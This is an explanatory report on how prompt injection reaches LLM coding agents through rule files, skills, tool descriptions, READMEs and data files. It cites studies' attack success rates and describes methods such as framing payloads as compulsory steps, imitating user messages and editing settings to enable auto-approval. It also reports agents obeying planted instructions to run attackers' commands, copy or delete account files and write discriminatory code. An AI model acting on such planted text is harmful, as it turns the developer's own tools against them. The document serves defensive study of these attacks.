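# Channels through which prompt injection reaches LLM coding agents, and why some work better than others

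## How outside text reaches a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. Examples include Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. When a developer asks for a bug fix or a new feature, the agent works out which files to open and which commands to run. Much of what it reads comes from other people, including a library's maintainers, strangers who file issues and people who wrote the web pages it finds in a search. Any of them can add an instruction for the agent to do something the developer never asked for, such as copying a password file or weakening a security check.

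In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read while doing a task for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction. The planted instruction is called the payload, and the place the agent reads it from, such as a README file or the body of an issue, is the channel.

Prompt injection works much better through some channels than others. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the same unsafe instruction in different files of one software project. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed the instruction in the README but ignored it in a data file, even though it read the text in both places. Explaining such differences first requires knowing how text gets from a file to the model.

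### The agent loop

The harness is the program around the model. It assembles the model's input, called the context, and offers the model tools. The model only takes in and produces text, so to open a file or run a command, it outputs a tool call, which the harness executes.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, laid out the process for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. In outline:

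1. The harness builds the first context from a system prompt (general instructions on how to behave), definitions of the tools, some information about the project and the user's request.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, for instance a request to list a directory.
3. The harness executes the tool call, if its permission rules allow this.
4. The harness appends the call and its result to the context and queries the model again.
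5. Once the model's output contains no tool call, the turn ends and the user gets the answer.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, describes an example session in its documentation. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model runs the test suite, which has three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model reports the fix in a sentence. The user typed only six words. The test output and both files came from the project, and nobody checked them before the model read them.

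Models are stateless: they keep nothing from one call to the next. So the harness has to send the history again each time, and in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. If C is the context at step k, then

C(k+1) = C(k) + call(k) + result(k)

where "+" means that one piece of text follows another. A planted sentence that arrives in the result of step 3 is therefore part of the input at step 4, at step 5 and at later steps too. The agent need not act on it at once for the attack to work.

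This design is common. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, each time the Copilot command-line agent calls the model, it also sends the system prompt, the user message and all earlier tool calls and results. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small research agent called Ark with an 18-line Python loop, and found the same control structure in Codex CLI and in the open-source agent OpenCode.

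Harnesses differ in how long they keep the text they read. Ark resends tool results from only its four most recent steps, plus a summary of what it has already looked at. Codex and Claude Code keep the history until it nears the model's context limit, then replace it with a shorter version. A payload from an early file read may drop out at that point or survive in paraphrase. According to Anthropic, Claude Code re-reads up to five files from the session after shortening the history, starting with the most recently modified, which can bring the payload back.

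A main agent can hand research to a subagent, which has its own context and returns only its final text. In the sample session of Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a subagent reads files totaling 6,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends back 420. A payload in those files would reach the subagent in full, but the main agent would receive only what the subagent wrote about its findings.

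The same sample session shows how little of the context the user wrote or can see. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types a 45-token request. The first four source files add 6,900 more, but the terminal shows only a single line with each file's name. It shortens search results and test output in the same way. A developer who watches the screen closely could therefore miss a payload in the model's context, even if the attacker did nothing to hide it.

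### Roles in one sequence of tokens

Before the model sees any of this, software converts the whole context into one sequence of tokens, each represented by an integer. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

p(next token | token 1, token 2, ..., token n)

A language model takes in instructions and the material it should treat only as data through a single input. A database, by contrast, can receive a query separately from the user's search terms, so that it never runs the search terms as commands.

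Each item in a Codex prompt is labeled with a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, then assistant (the model's own earlier output). Markers in the token sequence show where each item begins and which role it has. The prompt opens with a system message from OpenAI's server, followed by the tool definitions and the base instructions that ship with Codex. A developer message about file permissions and network access comes next. The user-role messages follow, with standing instructions from several sources, a description of the working directory, and finally the typed request. Tool results are added to the end of the sequence as items of a separate type.

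The markers identify where each piece of text came from, and developers train models to give more weight to some roles than to others, but the markers don't enforce anything. Tool results have to be able to influence what the model does next, because otherwise the agent couldn't react to a failing test. A deceptive error message can therefore change the agent's next action in the same way a genuine one does. Anthropic says the model also treats CLAUDE.md, the file where a project's developers leave standing instructions for Claude Code, "as context, not enforced configuration". A developer who wants to block an action regardless of what the model decides should use a hook, which is code that the harness runs before it executes a call.

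A message's role is also only a rough guide to who wrote the text. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message right after the system prompt, according to Anthropic. Codex also puts its standing instructions under the user role, and InfoQ's (2026) summary of Bolin's post lists AGENTS.md, the equivalent file that many agents share, as part of the input. The user label is accurate if the developer wrote the file, but misleading if the file came with a stranger's repository that the developer cloned. Claude Code's programming interface also returns tool results inside messages of the user type, so the model needs finer cues than the role to distinguish what the developer typed from what a file contained.

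Attackers can imitate those cues. Guo and colleagues trained a second model to write payloads. The text that worked against GPT-5.4 was made to look like a new message from the user and restated the user's real task.

### The first statement of the problem

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. People who wrote about prompt injection had previously assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get a chatbot to break its own rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that retrieves web pages or emails lets third parties write into the prompt, which blurs the line between data and instructions. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and some synthetic applications. Those results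 are too old to show how vulnerable current systems are, but the structural point still holds because the loop described above still feeds retrieved text and instructions to the model together.

"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) sorts the ways a payload can arrive into four groups. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves text somewhere for a system to retrieve; the paper already gives imported code from public repositories as an example for code completion. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text, for instance by email. Users can also deliver a payload themselves by pasting something they copied from a hostile page. The fourth group covers concealment, such as a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. Most channels into a coding agent are passive. Issues are closer to active delivery, since an outsider can file one on a public project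 and expect a maintainer, or the maintainer's agent, to look at it.

The main change since 2023 has been in the tools that read outside text. A coding agent can write bad code, run it and push the result, whereas a completion engine could only suggest it to a person.

### The channels

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) distinguish three levels of attacker access. A content injector can post issues, pull requests, code comments, documentation or web pages. A tool publisher can also release skills (packaged instructions for a particular job) and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside programs supply tools and data to an agent. A network attacker can also tamper with traffic between the agent and those servers. Maloyan and Namiot assume that none of the three can modify the system prompt. The table combines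 their list of delivery vectors with the vendors' accounts of what content loads and when.

| Channel | Who can write to it | When the agent receives it | Usual place in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The maker of the harness; sometimes the user, through settings | First, in every request | System or developer role |
| Tool descriptions | The maker of the harness; the publisher of an MCP server | At the start, or when the model looks for a tool | Tool definitions, ahead of the user's request |
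| Rule files (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | The user's team; anyone whose repository the user clones or whose change the team merges | At the start; for subdirectories, when the agent reads files there | User role |
| Skills | The skill's author | A one-line description at the start, the full text on use | Depends on the harness |
| Memory notes | The agent, on the basis of earlier sessions | At the start | Startup context |
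| README, documentation, code comments, data files | Contributors to the project and to code it has copied in | When the agent opens or searches the file | Tool result |
| Issues, pull requests, review comments | On a public project, almost anyone with an account | When the agent fetches them | Tool result; user role if the user pastes the text |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page | When the agent searches or follows a link | Tool result |
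| Package metadata | The package's publisher | When the agent inspects or installs a dependency | Tool result |
| Command output | Whoever controls the program, or the data that it prints | After the command has run | Tool result |

Some of these entries depend on settings. By default, Claude Code loads only the names of MCP tools at the start and fetches full definitions when needed, so a poisoned description may never enter a session that doesn't need the tool. If the user turns this off, every request includes every definition. A Claude Code user can also run a shell command by typing an exclamation mark before it. Both the command and its output then enter the context as part of the user's own message, though this doesn't make the output any more trustworthy.

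Outsiders don't write directly to an agent's memory notes, but the agent writes them after reading text that outsiders wrote. Greshake and colleagues raised the possibility that an injection could copy itself into stored memory and so outlast the session in which it arrived.

Text in the channels near the top of the table reaches the model almost automatically and in a privileged position, but to plant it, an attacker has to get a change merged, a repository cloned or a server installed. Text in the channels further down is very easy to plant, but it reaches the model only if the agent opens the right file.

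### Delivery, compliance and execution

An attack through any of these channels has to clear several hurdles in a row, and the chance of clearing them all is a product:

P(success) = P(delivered) × P(complies, given delivery) × P(the action is permitted and works, given compliance)

Delivery means that the planted text enters the model's context. Compliance means that the model then acts on it. The last factor, execution for short, covers everything that can still stop the action, such as a permission rule, a sandbox, a missing tool, or a command that fails. The formula does not assume that the factors are independent, because each one is conditional on those before it.

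This invented example has two channels and assumes, for now, that every attempted action works. Agents read channel A in 5% of runs and obey what they find there 90% of the time. They read channel B in 80% of runs and obey what they find there 20% of the time.

A: 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%

B: 0.80 × 0.20 = 16%

An attack through channel B is more than three times as likely to succeed as one through channel A, although the model is far more suspicious of B. If the harness blocks three out of four of the actions that B's payload calls for, B's success rate falls to 4%, just below A's, with no change to the model or the text.

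How often injected text reaches the model depends on the task, the model and the harness. Rule files in the project root reach it in nearly every run if the harness loads them at startup. A README reaches it only if the agent opens the file, and agents differ greatly in how often they do. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs. Even if it followed every injection it read there, attacks through those files would succeed in under 5% of runs.

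When an injected instruction reaches a model and the attack fails, the model usually ignores the instruction without mentioning it. Guo and colleagues examined such failures on a set of office, banking and travel tasks. GPT-5.4 explicitly refused or flagged the instruction in 33.2% of them and carried on as if it had not been there in the other 66.8%. For the older GPT-4o, refusals made up 0.7%. A developer who finds no warning in an agent's log therefore cannot conclude that the agent encountered no injected instructions.

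In the same breakdown, 18.0% of GPT-4o's failures were cases where the agent tried to do what the payload asked but could not carry it out. For GPT-5.4 the figure was zero. In a coding agent, whoever configures the harness largely controls whether such an attempt succeeds. Ark has five tools, none of which sends data over the network, and it shows the user a proposed patch before applying it. Codex describes a sandbox to the model, but that sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers must provide their own safeguards. An instruction the agent obeys could therefore fail through the shell and succeed through an MCP server. Blocking a call does not always stop the attack either. When Claude Code denies a tool call, the model receives the rejection as a tool result and typically tries another approach, with the payload still in its context.

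### What a published rate measures

The usual measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. It corresponds to the product of delivery, compliance and execution. Guo and colleagues mostly report a conditional attack success rate, which counts only runs in which the payload was delivered, meaning that its exact text appears in what the agent retrieved. The conditional rate therefore corresponds to compliance times execution.

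Guo and colleagues took steps to make it likely that the agent would read the payload. They ran each coding task three times without a payload to find files that the agent opened every time, and they began each task with a request to list the files and skim the documentation. These steps are sensible for a study of how models treat different files, but they prevent the study from showing how exposed an ordinary user is, because a developer who types "fix this bug" has not asked the agent to list files or skim documentation.

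Conditional rates are unstable when delivery is rare. If an agent opens a file in 5 runs out of 100, one extra success moves the conditional rate by 20 percentage points. Guo and colleagues call their documentation figures for Gemini unstable for this reason. There may also be a selection effect, because an agent that chooses to open a TODO file may already be looking for things to do. In that case, its compliance rate is a poor guide to how often it would comply if a harness inserted the same file into every session.

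For the invented channels, a study that reports conditional rates would put A ahead, at 90% against 20%, while a study that counts all runs would put B ahead, at 16% against 4.5%. Both studies would be correct, but someone who compared A's rate from the first with B's rate from the second would wrongly conclude that A is more than five times as dangerous.

Even two conditional rates may not be comparable, because compliance depends on the payload's wording. In Guo and colleagues' tests against GPT-5.4, three standard attack templates never succeeded, while the trained attacker's text succeeded in 33.3% of cases. The templates failed even in the positions the trained attacker had chosen, and every payload in this comparison was delivered. The same channel would therefore look safe in a paper that tested it with a template and dangerous in one that used optimised text.

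An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. Some studies count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works. Real attackers also get several attempts, because many agents read a payload in a popular repository. If the runs were independent, 20 of them would give hypothetical channel A a 60% chance of at least one success, and channel B a 97% chance. Papers do not always make clear whether they report the rate per run or per campaign.

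Maloyan and Namiot's survey reports three different kinds of percentage side by side: the share of attack types that compromise at least one platform, the success rate of payloads planted in rule files, and the rate at which attacks evade detection software. All three come from other people's experiments, which Maloyan and Namiot did not replicate. The survey is useful for identifying where attacks come from, but ranking the channels requires measurements that vary the channel while keeping the model, harness, task and payload fixed, together with a count of how often the injected text reached the agent.

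## Rule files, skills and tool descriptions

Developers write rule files and skills for agents to obey, and a tool description tells the model what to do with one tool. Because all three normally contain instructions, a model can't treat text there as suspicious merely because it gives an instruction, as it could in a data file. Most of this text also reaches the model before the work begins, so an attack's success depends mainly on whether the model complies and whether anything stops the action.

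### Where the text goes

Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md files in the user's home folder, the repository and its subdirectories, and merges them from general to specific. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, it doesn't summarize or truncate them, so the model receives even the last lines of a long file. The harness also appears to add a standard preface instructing the model to adhere to the instructions below it, which zhanghandong quotes in *CLAUDE.md*, a chapter of an unofficial guide to Claude Code's source. The preface's exact position is uncertain, because zhanghandong places it in the system prompt, whereas Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as a user message. In either position, it would apply to a stranger's file as much as to the developer's own.

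OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that developers using Codex can keep one AGENTS.md for all their projects and others in each repository. Bolin notes that the more specific instructions generally come later in the context. According to agentconfig-ing, another unofficial guide, Codex turns each file into a separate user-role message with a header naming its directory, and files closer to the working directory override those above them. The guide also says that GitHub Copilot uses only the nearest AGENTS.md. If the guide is right, a file planted in a subdirectory could override the project's main rules in Codex and replace them in Copilot.

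According to OpenAI's *Customization*, Codex loads a skill's name and description first, its main file (SKILL.md) once it chooses the skill, and reference files or scripts only as needed. The user can invoke a skill by name, but the model can also choose one on its own. Claude Code loads skills in much the same way, and Anthropic contrasts this with CLAUDE.md, which loads whether or not the task calls for it. A payload in the body of a skill therefore isn't loaded until a task fits the skill's description. But the attacker also writes the description, and could make it fit many tasks.

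Tool descriptions come very early in the context. Codex puts tools from MCP servers in the same list as its built-in ones, so a third party's description of a weather tool can appear a few lines below OpenAI's description of the shell. *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System* (Xie, Luo et al., 2025) likewise describes agents that add tool descriptions to the system prompt at startup.

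### What the user agrees to

Most harnesses ask the user about an unfamiliar project folder before working in it, but not about the text inside. Claude Code shows a trust dialog the first time someone starts it in a folder, and Anthropic lists a separate approval prompt for MCP servers defined in the project's configuration. A skill folder that bundles hooks or servers as a plugin also needs the trust dialog.

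According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex ignores a project's `.codex` folder, including its configuration, hooks and local rules, until the user trusts the project. AGENTS.md and the repository's skills are outside that folder, so this restriction alone does not keep them from the model. CoCo Desktop, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, is stricter in its editor view. In an untrusted folder, it blocks the chat and disables the project's skills, prompt files and MCP servers, so text planted in the project has no model session to enter.

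The user's consent may not mean much. Vaughan (2026), in *The TrustFall Vulnerability*, examined four tools whose trust prompts all default to "yes". He also reports that Claude Code 2.1 replaced an explicit warning about MCP servers with a general safety check that doesn't mention them. This seems to conflict with the separate approval prompt described in Anthropic's documentation, though the two accounts may concern different versions or settings. Declining is not very practical either, since the agent then typically falls back to a limited read-only mode or does not work as expected, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*.

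Sometimes there is no question at all. Anthropic disables trust verification when Claude Code runs non-interactively, as it does in automated pipelines.

### AIShellJack

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a poisoned rule file makes an agent run an attacker's command. The researchers took five rule files from a public collection with over 33,000 stars on GitHub and paired each with a matching open-source project. In each test, their framework, AIShellJack, added one malicious request to the rule file. The 314 requests came from Atomic Red Team, a library of small attacks that security teams use to test their defenses, and covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of real attackers' methods. The researchers removed openly hostile words such as "steal" and put every request into the same short template, which presented it as a required step.

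In each test, the user made a harmless request to refactor the codebase according to the rules. The agents were Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, both set to run commands without user approval. Each test ran once and lasted at most three minutes.

With Cursor in Auto mode, where it picks the model itself, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. Liu and colleagues also compared editors and models on the TypeScript project.

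| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Cursor (Auto) | 83.4% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Liu and colleagues' breakdown of outcomes gives 73.9% for Cursor with Gemini, and only that figure adds up to 100% with the failures. With either figure, Copilot was safer than Cursor with both models, while Gemini was less safe than Claude in Cursor but safer in Copilot. Permissions can't explain this, because both editors would have run any command. In Copilot, Gemini ran commands, all of them harmless, in 44.9% of tests, against 11.5% in Cursor. Something in the harness made the same model less likely to follow the planted request. The researchers had no access to the editors' internal logs and could not determine what it was.

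Success also depended on the attacker's goal. In Cursor's Auto mode, across all five projects, requests to gather information about the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for access to credentials, 62.7% for persistence (keeping a foothold on the machine) and 55.6% for exfiltration (sending data out). Exfiltration had the lowest rate of the eleven goals, though its figure rests on only nine payloads. Part of the gap between information gathering and exfiltration may exist because a request to list environment variables looks like routine debugging, while a request to upload files does not. Maloyan and Namiot's survey lists exfiltration as the most successful goal, at 84%, and persistence as the least, at 41%, but those numbers are the highest and lowest rates across projects and editors.

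Liu and colleagues defined success loosely, counting any test in which the agent ran a command that shared a fifth of its words with the expected one, or shared anything beyond routine setup. Even so, when they checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand, the automatic verdict was right in 99.1% of them. In the same sample, 89.6% of the successful attacks fully carried out the malicious action. If that share holds across all the results, the headline success rate of 84% falls to about 75% when only fully completed attacks are counted.

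A smaller test showed that success depends heavily on how the payload is worded. Liu and colleagues ran 20 of the payloads in Cursor's Auto mode and changed the user's request in four ways, sometimes leaving out any mention of the rule file. Between 15 and 19 attacks worked each time, so the developer's phrasing made little difference. They then varied the payload's framing. When a sentence marked the step as compulsory, 17 attacks worked. When the payload gave only a reason for the step, none did, and with almost no framing, one did. The file, the agent and the underlying commands were the same throughout. Twenty single runs is a small sample, but a drop from 17 to none is too large to be noise, so one success rate can't describe rule files as a channel.

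### What automatic execution contributes

AIShellJack's rates don't include any protection from permission prompts, because the tests ran with automatic execution on. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that developers frequently turn it on to save time. They did not repeat the tests with approval required, so their data don't show how much permission prompts would help. That would depend mostly on how carefully the developer reads each one. In one run, Cursor with Gemini described a change to the machine's login settings as sensitive and asked the user to review the commands first, but in automatic mode commands run without waiting for a review.

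They did test a payload meant to get around a ban on terminal commands. It told the agent to write the malicious command into a source file, where it would take effect when someone ran the program. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the agent produced code that contained the malicious pattern. This is higher than the direct attack's success rate on any project, but the two rates measure different things. Code in a file does nothing until it runs, and a developer who reads the changes first may catch it. Requiring approval gives the developer a chance to intervene, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow the injected instructions.

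Automatic execution is not always the developer's choice. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in Copilot that let a planted instruction make the agent edit its own settings file and turn on automatic approval. Later injections could then run commands without asking the user for approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 by requiring the user to enable the setting explicitly.

### Whether the 2025 rates still hold

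These measurements date from mid-2025, and the models tested are several generations old. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the range of 41% to 84%, but that range comes from the same tests on the same versions of Cursor and Copilot, so it does not measure current agents either.

The original payloads would probably do worse today. AIShellJack used one fixed template, and in the tests by Guo and colleagues described earlier, fixed templates failed against GPT-5.4 where payloads tuned to the model sometimes worked. The comparison may not hold, though, because those templates arrived in material the agent fetched, and a model may well give more weight to a file that the harness presents as the project's rules. The 2025 range is therefore neither an estimate nor an upper limit for a current agent.

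Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a scan by Snyk, a security company, that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from the largest public registries. To publish a skill, an author needed only a Markdown file and a week-old GitHub account. A developer who installs skills freely will therefore sooner or later encounter a bad one, but these figures do not show how often an agent would obey it. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware, evidently because their makers did not want to rely on prompt injection alone.

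### Tool descriptions

A hostile tool description can work even if the agent never calls the tool. The description only has to get the model to misuse another tool, such as the one that runs shell commands. The model receives the description whatever the user asks, so the attack does not depend on a particular request.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QueryIPI*, tested this with a search procedure in which one model repeatedly rewrote a description and another scored the results. They built simulated versions of Cursor, Copilot, Cline, Trae and Windsurf from those products' leaked internal prompts and ran them on Claude 4 Sonnet. They tested each agent on all 100 combinations of ten malicious commands and ten user requests. They compared the resulting descriptions with a handwritten one from their group's earlier work.

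| Setting | QueryIPI | Handwritten description |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated agents on Claude 4 Sonnet | 87% | 50% |
| The same simulations on GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 10% |
| The five real products | 50% | 2% |

People are likely to quote the top row, but it is the least realistic. The simulated agents ran no tools, and success depended only on the model's first response. The user requests came from a large collection of chatbot conversations, not from software projects. On real products, QueryIPI's success rate fell by almost half, and the handwritten attack's fell almost to zero. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to defenses inside the products and to other differences from the simulation. Still, 50% on real products is a serious result for an attack written without knowing what the user will ask.

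The attacks in the top row also used the target's internal prompt and eight sample requests. With two sample requests, the average was 70%, and without the internal prompt it fell to 20%. Using an older or similar prompt that was publicly available online brought it back to 71%. Keeping the current prompt secret would therefore do little to protect a product once an earlier version had leaked.

The middle row shows that a description tuned to one model may not work on another. On the simulated Copilot, the rate was 85% with Claude but about zero with each of the other three models. On Cline, it was 95% with both Claude and GPT-5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer has selected would have to guess or write several versions.

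In the earlier study, Xie, Luo and colleagues used real products from the start and compared two forms of attack. In one, the tool description contained an instruction for the agent to run a harmful command. In the other, the description contained an instruction for the agent to call the tool as part of its setup, and the tool's result then contained the command. The user asked for a maze game in both cases. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts.

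| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4, description alone | Claude Sonnet 4, description and result | GPT-5, description alone | GPT-5, description and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Cline | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Trae | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Windsurf | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Copilot | 3 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 9 | – | – |

They tried 25 combinations of coding agent and model. The description alone failed every time in 19 of them, while the two-part attack failed every time in only two. But the description alone worked in all ten attempts on Windsurf with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on Cline with Grok 4 it worked six times while the two-part attack never worked.

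The experiment by Xie and colleagues shows that an agent's resistance to a hostile tool description is weak evidence of how it will behave after it has called the tool. This is somewhat narrower than their own conclusion, that tool results greatly widen the opening for an attacker. They never planted the command in a tool result without a prepared description, so the result alone might account for most of the attack's success. The descriptions in the two-part attack were also longer. The next section covers a simpler comparison, in which one fixed payload is placed in a tool description and in project files.

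### Whether the attacker already controls the repository

Someone who can edit a project's rule file can usually edit its code as well. Such a person may have little reason to persuade a model, since a few malicious lines in the test suite would run on the developer's machine anyway.

For a cloned repository, this objection is largely right. The attacker wrote everything in it, and most developers clone a project in order to run it. The attacker's code may even run before they do so. Datadog Security Labs found that once a user had trusted a repository, Codex started an attacker-controlled process named in the project's MCP settings, before the first prompt. In Claude Code, automatic Git checks ran a program that the repository supplied. Neither attack needed a response from the model, so an injected instruction that works only some of the time is less useful to the attacker.

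Prompt injection does offer the attacker something if the developer runs strangers' code only in an isolated container but has connected the agent to private repositories or an issue tracker. The agent can then reach accounts that the code can't.

The objection also doesn't cover the situation AIShellJack imitates, in which a developer copies a rule file from a public collection into their own project. No code comes with the file, and its author has no other access to the project. The same is true of a text-only skill. A skill that comes with scripts is closer to an ordinary software package, and calls for the same caution as any package from a stranger.

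Outside contributors control nothing until a maintainer accepts their change. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes a maintainer who trusts their own repository when they first start the agent, and months later reviews pull requests from strangers. If the maintainer checks out a contributor's branch, the contributor's files, including any rule file, are in a folder that the agent already trusts. Mindgard describes a slower version, in which a harmful change to the project's settings arrives through a normal commit and the agent launches the changed command without asking again. Both cases involve code that the agent starts, but the same gap exists for text, because the agent keeps trusting a folder after the instructions in it change. Reviewers may also check a new sentence in AGENTS.md less carefully than a new line of code. Vaughan points out that automated reviews with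 Claude Code's GitHub Action run without any trust dialog.

Publishers of tool servers don't control the repository, but some can run code on the developer's machine, which is more useful to an attacker. Vaughan stresses that an MCP server running there is an ordinary program with the user's full privileges. It can read files or open network connections without the model's help. In the study by Xie, Luo and colleagues, the hostile tool on Cursor was a local Python script. It could presumably have run the harmful command itself, so the experiment is better evidence that a tool can influence the model than that the attack gives an attacker new access.

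The tool description matters when the server is remote, because the publisher's code runs on the publisher's own computers and reaches the developer's machine through the text it sends. Approving such a server once isn't enough. MCP lets a server announce a changed list of tools in the middle of a session, as Bolin mentions when discussing a caching problem, so the model may later read a different description from the one the developer approved.

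## Documentation, code comments and data files

Most rule files and tool descriptions reach the model automatically, but READMEs, source files and data files reach it only if the agent opens them. A README often lists setup commands that the developer wants the agent to run. Comments mostly explain nearby code, although some describe work that still needs doing. A table of temperatures normally contains no instructions. An agent that took these differences into account would follow an instruction in a README more readily than the same instruction in a table, and Guo and colleagues found roughly this pattern with GPT-5.4. However, their result is narrower than its headline figure suggests, and other features of the experiment could explain part of it.

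### The same payload in different files

Guo and colleagues built ten coding tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a public collection of command-line tasks for testing agents. Each combined two to five of the originals, such as modernizing a COBOL program, solving a maze or writing a file compressor. Every subtask had its own folder inside one project, so the agent had reason to open many kinds of files in a single run.

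The researchers planted text in 19 files across these projects. A README and a TODO list sat in the top folder. The subtask folders held eight source files, in six programming languages, and nine files that the researchers classed as data. In each test, they added one instruction to the start, middle or end of one file, and a script then checked whether the agent had carried it out. They tested seven goals and worded the instruction for a given goal the same way in every file.

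The table gives GPT-5.4's conditional attack success rates, the percentage of attacks that succeeded in runs where the agent read the planted text. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also put the payload at the end of the user's prompt and at the end of the command-running tool's description.

| Attacker's goal | User prompt | Tool description | README | TODO | Code files | Data files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
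| List the project's files and save the list | 100 | 100 | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 |
| Add a database function open to SQL injection | 100 | 97 | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 |
| Copy the system's account file | 100 | 100 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Write a function that discriminates between applicants | 100 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Redefine a common command so that it deletes files | 67 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the system's account file | 66 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
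| Fetch an attacker's web page and follow it | ≤3 | ≤3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A function open to SQL injection puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so the visitor can add commands of their own.)

The web-page goal almost never worked through any channel, even the user's prompt, so it can't help rank the channels. Across the other six goals, the average success rate was 94% for the tool description, 30% for the README, 21% for the TODO list, 12% for data files and 7% for code files. With the same payload, the tool description was about three times as effective as the README.

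The 94% from Guo and colleagues doesn't contradict the tests by Xie, Luo and colleagues, in which a command placed only in a tool description usually failed on real products. Xie, Luo and colleagues added an unfamiliar tool, while Guo and colleagues changed the description of the agent's own command tool, which it needs for nearly everything. An attacker who can edit that description already controls the harness. The two studies also used different models and harnesses.

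The two comparison columns help to explain the zeros further right. When the instruction was in the user's prompt or the tool description, GPT-5.4 deleted the account file in about two-thirds of runs and wrote the discriminatory function every time. It was therefore able to do both and didn't always refuse, so the outcome changed because the instruction came from a different place.

### The trust region effect

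Guo and colleagues call this pattern the trust region effect, meaning that agents treat some parts of their environment as more trustworthy than others, so the same payload succeeds at different rates in different places. The name describes behavior, and the researchers list as a limitation that they didn't look inside the model for anything that corresponds to trust.

The effect also appears outside coding, so it isn't peculiar to READMEs. On office, banking and travel tasks, GPT-4o followed payloads in web pages and reviews 55% to 64% of the time, but those in emails 19% to 36% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current risk.

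It is also hard to predict where an injection will work. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose the places where a fixed payload was most likely to succeed, and compared its choices with a simple ranking of places by average success in earlier runs. With one attempt per case on office, banking and travel tasks, the payload succeeded 53% of the time when placed using the ranking and 42% when placed by GPT-5.4. On coding tasks the two methods did about equally well. A developer probably can't rely on a model to identify dangerous files either.

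Other factors can matter as much as placement. GPT-5.4 followed the fixed payload in 12.2% of coding cases, but in only 0.3% of cases on the office, banking and travel tasks. The attacker's goals in those tasks were different, such as transferring money and sending out passport numbers, so the kind of action requested may account for much of the gap. The newer GPT-5.6 followed the payload in 0.6% of coding cases. A later section compares the models in detail.

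### Where the 2.6-fold difference comes from

Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 followed instructions in documentation, meaning the README and the TODO list, 2.6 times as often on average as the same instructions in code or data files. Simple averages of the published rates give nearly the same ratio:

README and TODO: (26.0% + 17.7%) / 2 = 21.9%

Code and data files: (6.3% + 10.0%) / 2 = 8.1%

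Ratio: 21.9 / 8.1 = 2.7

The gap between 2.7 and 2.6 presumably comes from rounding or from giving more weight to files the agent read more often. Splitting the average by goal is more informative.

| Goals | README and TODO | Code and data files |
|---|---|---|
| File list and SQL injection | 71% | 22% |
| The other five | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| All seven | 21.9% | 8.1% |

Documentation's whole advantage comes from goals that look like ordinary project work. On the other five goals combined, it did slightly worse than code and data files. Copying the account file did better in documentation, at 8.5% against 3.5%, but only because of the README, since the TODO list scored zero. The discriminatory function instead did best in code files, at 10%.

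The discriminatory function did better in code files, but this wasn't simply because a request for a new function seems more natural in a file full of functions. The SQL injection payload also asked for a new function, and it worked in 79% of README runs and 11% of code-file runs.

The smaller differences may be noise. Ten tasks and three positions give 30 README runs per goal if each combination ran once. The percentages are consistent with the agent reading the payload in 29 of those runs, with 25 successes for the file list, 23 for SQL injection and 5 for the account file. If so, the README's lead in file theft is based on five successful runs. The gaps for the file list and SQL injection are much too large to be chance.

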